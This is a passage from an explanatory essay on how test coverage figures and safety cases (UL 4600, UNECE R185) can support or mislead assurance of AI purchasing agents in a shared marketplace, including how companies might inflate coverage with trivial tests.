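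After one company's change, 160 of the 408 items need new tests, 40 for the agent alone and 120 for the groups it belongs to. If coverage had been 100%, it would fall to 61%. To know which results still apply, the companies need a log of every agent's exact model, prompt and tools, and an agreement to report changes. They also need to monitor the market after release, since agents can adapt to one another without any change a log would record.

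Research has paid little attention to how long test results remain valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on agent validation by their main concern, and counted 105 on behaviour and only 14 on validity over time. These numbers measure the amount of research, not its quality.

Some safeguards work no matter which agents take part. If the marketplace rejects every offer above a fixed ceiling, no price can exceed it. Similarly, a gate in front of a booking system can block unconfirmed changes. The argument then no longer has to cover the danger that the rule prevents, but it still has to cover others, such as agents ordering the wrong goods.

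### Coverage inside a safety case

Engineers often present such an argument as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, sets requirements for safety cases. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that it is a standard for how a company argues that its vehicles are safe, not a test.

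A safety case for the market might begin with the claim that the agents do not push prices above what human buyers would pay. This claim would break down into smaller ones, including the five premises, each with its own evidence. The coverage figure would support only the claim that the tests had reached the listed situations. The second list of dangers would support the claim that the list of situations was good enough. Joint tests would support the claim about the environment, and the log of changes would show which agents the results applied to.

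The University of York's *Situation hyperspace* (2020) gives situation coverage a similar role in the safety case for a driverless car. The coverage figure comes from simulated driving, and the case also draws on formal analysis, tests of the software's structure, and drives on closed courses and public roads.

Alexander and colleagues argue that several weak claims can together support a strong one. They write that testing alone cannot show that software fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, but it can contribute to claims several orders of magnitude stronger. They think the explicit rationale for MC/DC, the criterion for critical airborne software, is very weak, and that requiring it is justifiable only because aviation does not rely on it alone. Combining evidence helps less when the pieces share a weakness. If the companies measure coverage and hire a team to attack the agents,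 but do both in a simulated market whose prices never react, neither exercise will reveal the price rise.

UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail criteria, according to UL (Underwriters Laboratories), the non-profit organisation that created it. The standard's scope, as listed by ANSI (the American National Standards Institute), describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes a safety case decides what "safe" means. The five companies could define it as "no agent exceeds its spending limit", and their original tests would support that claim while prices doubled.

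The people making the argument have less freedom when the standard of comparison comes from outside. According to UL Standards & Engagement, which now maintains UL 4600, the proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require makers of autonomous trucks to show in a safety case that their trucks are at least as safe as trucks without automated driving. The claim about human buyers would give the market an outside standard too.

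### Why a figure is still worth reporting

If a company reports "190 of 200", an outsider can ask which ten items it missed. An outsider who reads the list can also notice that no item mentions more than one agent. The marketplace in the example could have discovered its gap this way. An outsider told only that the agents had "passed extensive testing" could not find either problem.

The figure also helps compare releases. If tests of the next version cover only 150 of the same 200 items, somebody should explain the drop from 95% to 75%, even if nobody knows how much safety the 95% represented. The comparison needs a fixed list of items, and a company can maintain one for its own releases more easily than competitors can agree on one.

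An auditor can choose any item counted as covered, ask for the log and check what happened in the run. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard. Such an audit is much harder when a team's only evidence is its impression that it has tested enough.

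Alexander and colleagues add that anyone who calls a set of tests adequate is already claiming that it covers an adequate range of situations. A coverage measure makes this claim precise enough for others to challenge, and drawing up the list of situations may remind testers of some they had forgotten.

### When the figure becomes a target

Regulators have begun to ask for coverage targets. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a manufacturer's safety case must state the method, metrics and targets it used to judge whether its tests reasonably covered the conditions the vehicle is designed for. Assessors can reject the case if the tests did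 not. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in emphasising this part of the rules. A report of the drafting sessions, published on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, describes the draft as relying more on safety cases and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

A required coverage figure gives companies a reason to raise the number rather than gain the knowledge it should represent. If the marketplace requires 95% coverage of the 408 items, the companies could add 208 one-day runs in which every agent buys a single box, one run for each missing combination of group and product. Coverage would rise from 47% to 98%. The average price would move by at most 2% in each run, so the tests would still miss the doubling.

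Alexander and colleagues warn of this kind of patchwork, in which each test covers one item but barely challenges the system. They consider coverage criteria especially harmful when a program generates tests only to satisfy them. The companies could also declare the ten hardest of the original items too unlikely to matter and remove them from the list. This would raise the coverage figure without any new tests.

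Managers who never see the list may then hear the figure and take 98% to mean that almost nothing can go wrong. Reid and colleagues tell testers to consider what happens if a benchmark misses critical failures and people still use its results to justify deployment. In the market, the companies might stop having employees approve purchases because coverage is so high. That would remove the safeguard most likely to stop the price rise and make the market more dangerous than if nobody had calculated a figure.

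An assessor might not prevent this. Under UL 4600, the assessor can work for the developer, and the developer does not have to publish the safety case.

These dangers come mainly from the required percentage. The marketplace could instead set no threshold and require companies to publish their lists and logs, with a reason for every gap. Companies could still fill the lists with easy tests, so outside testers would need to choose some of the scenarios and decide how long each run lasts.
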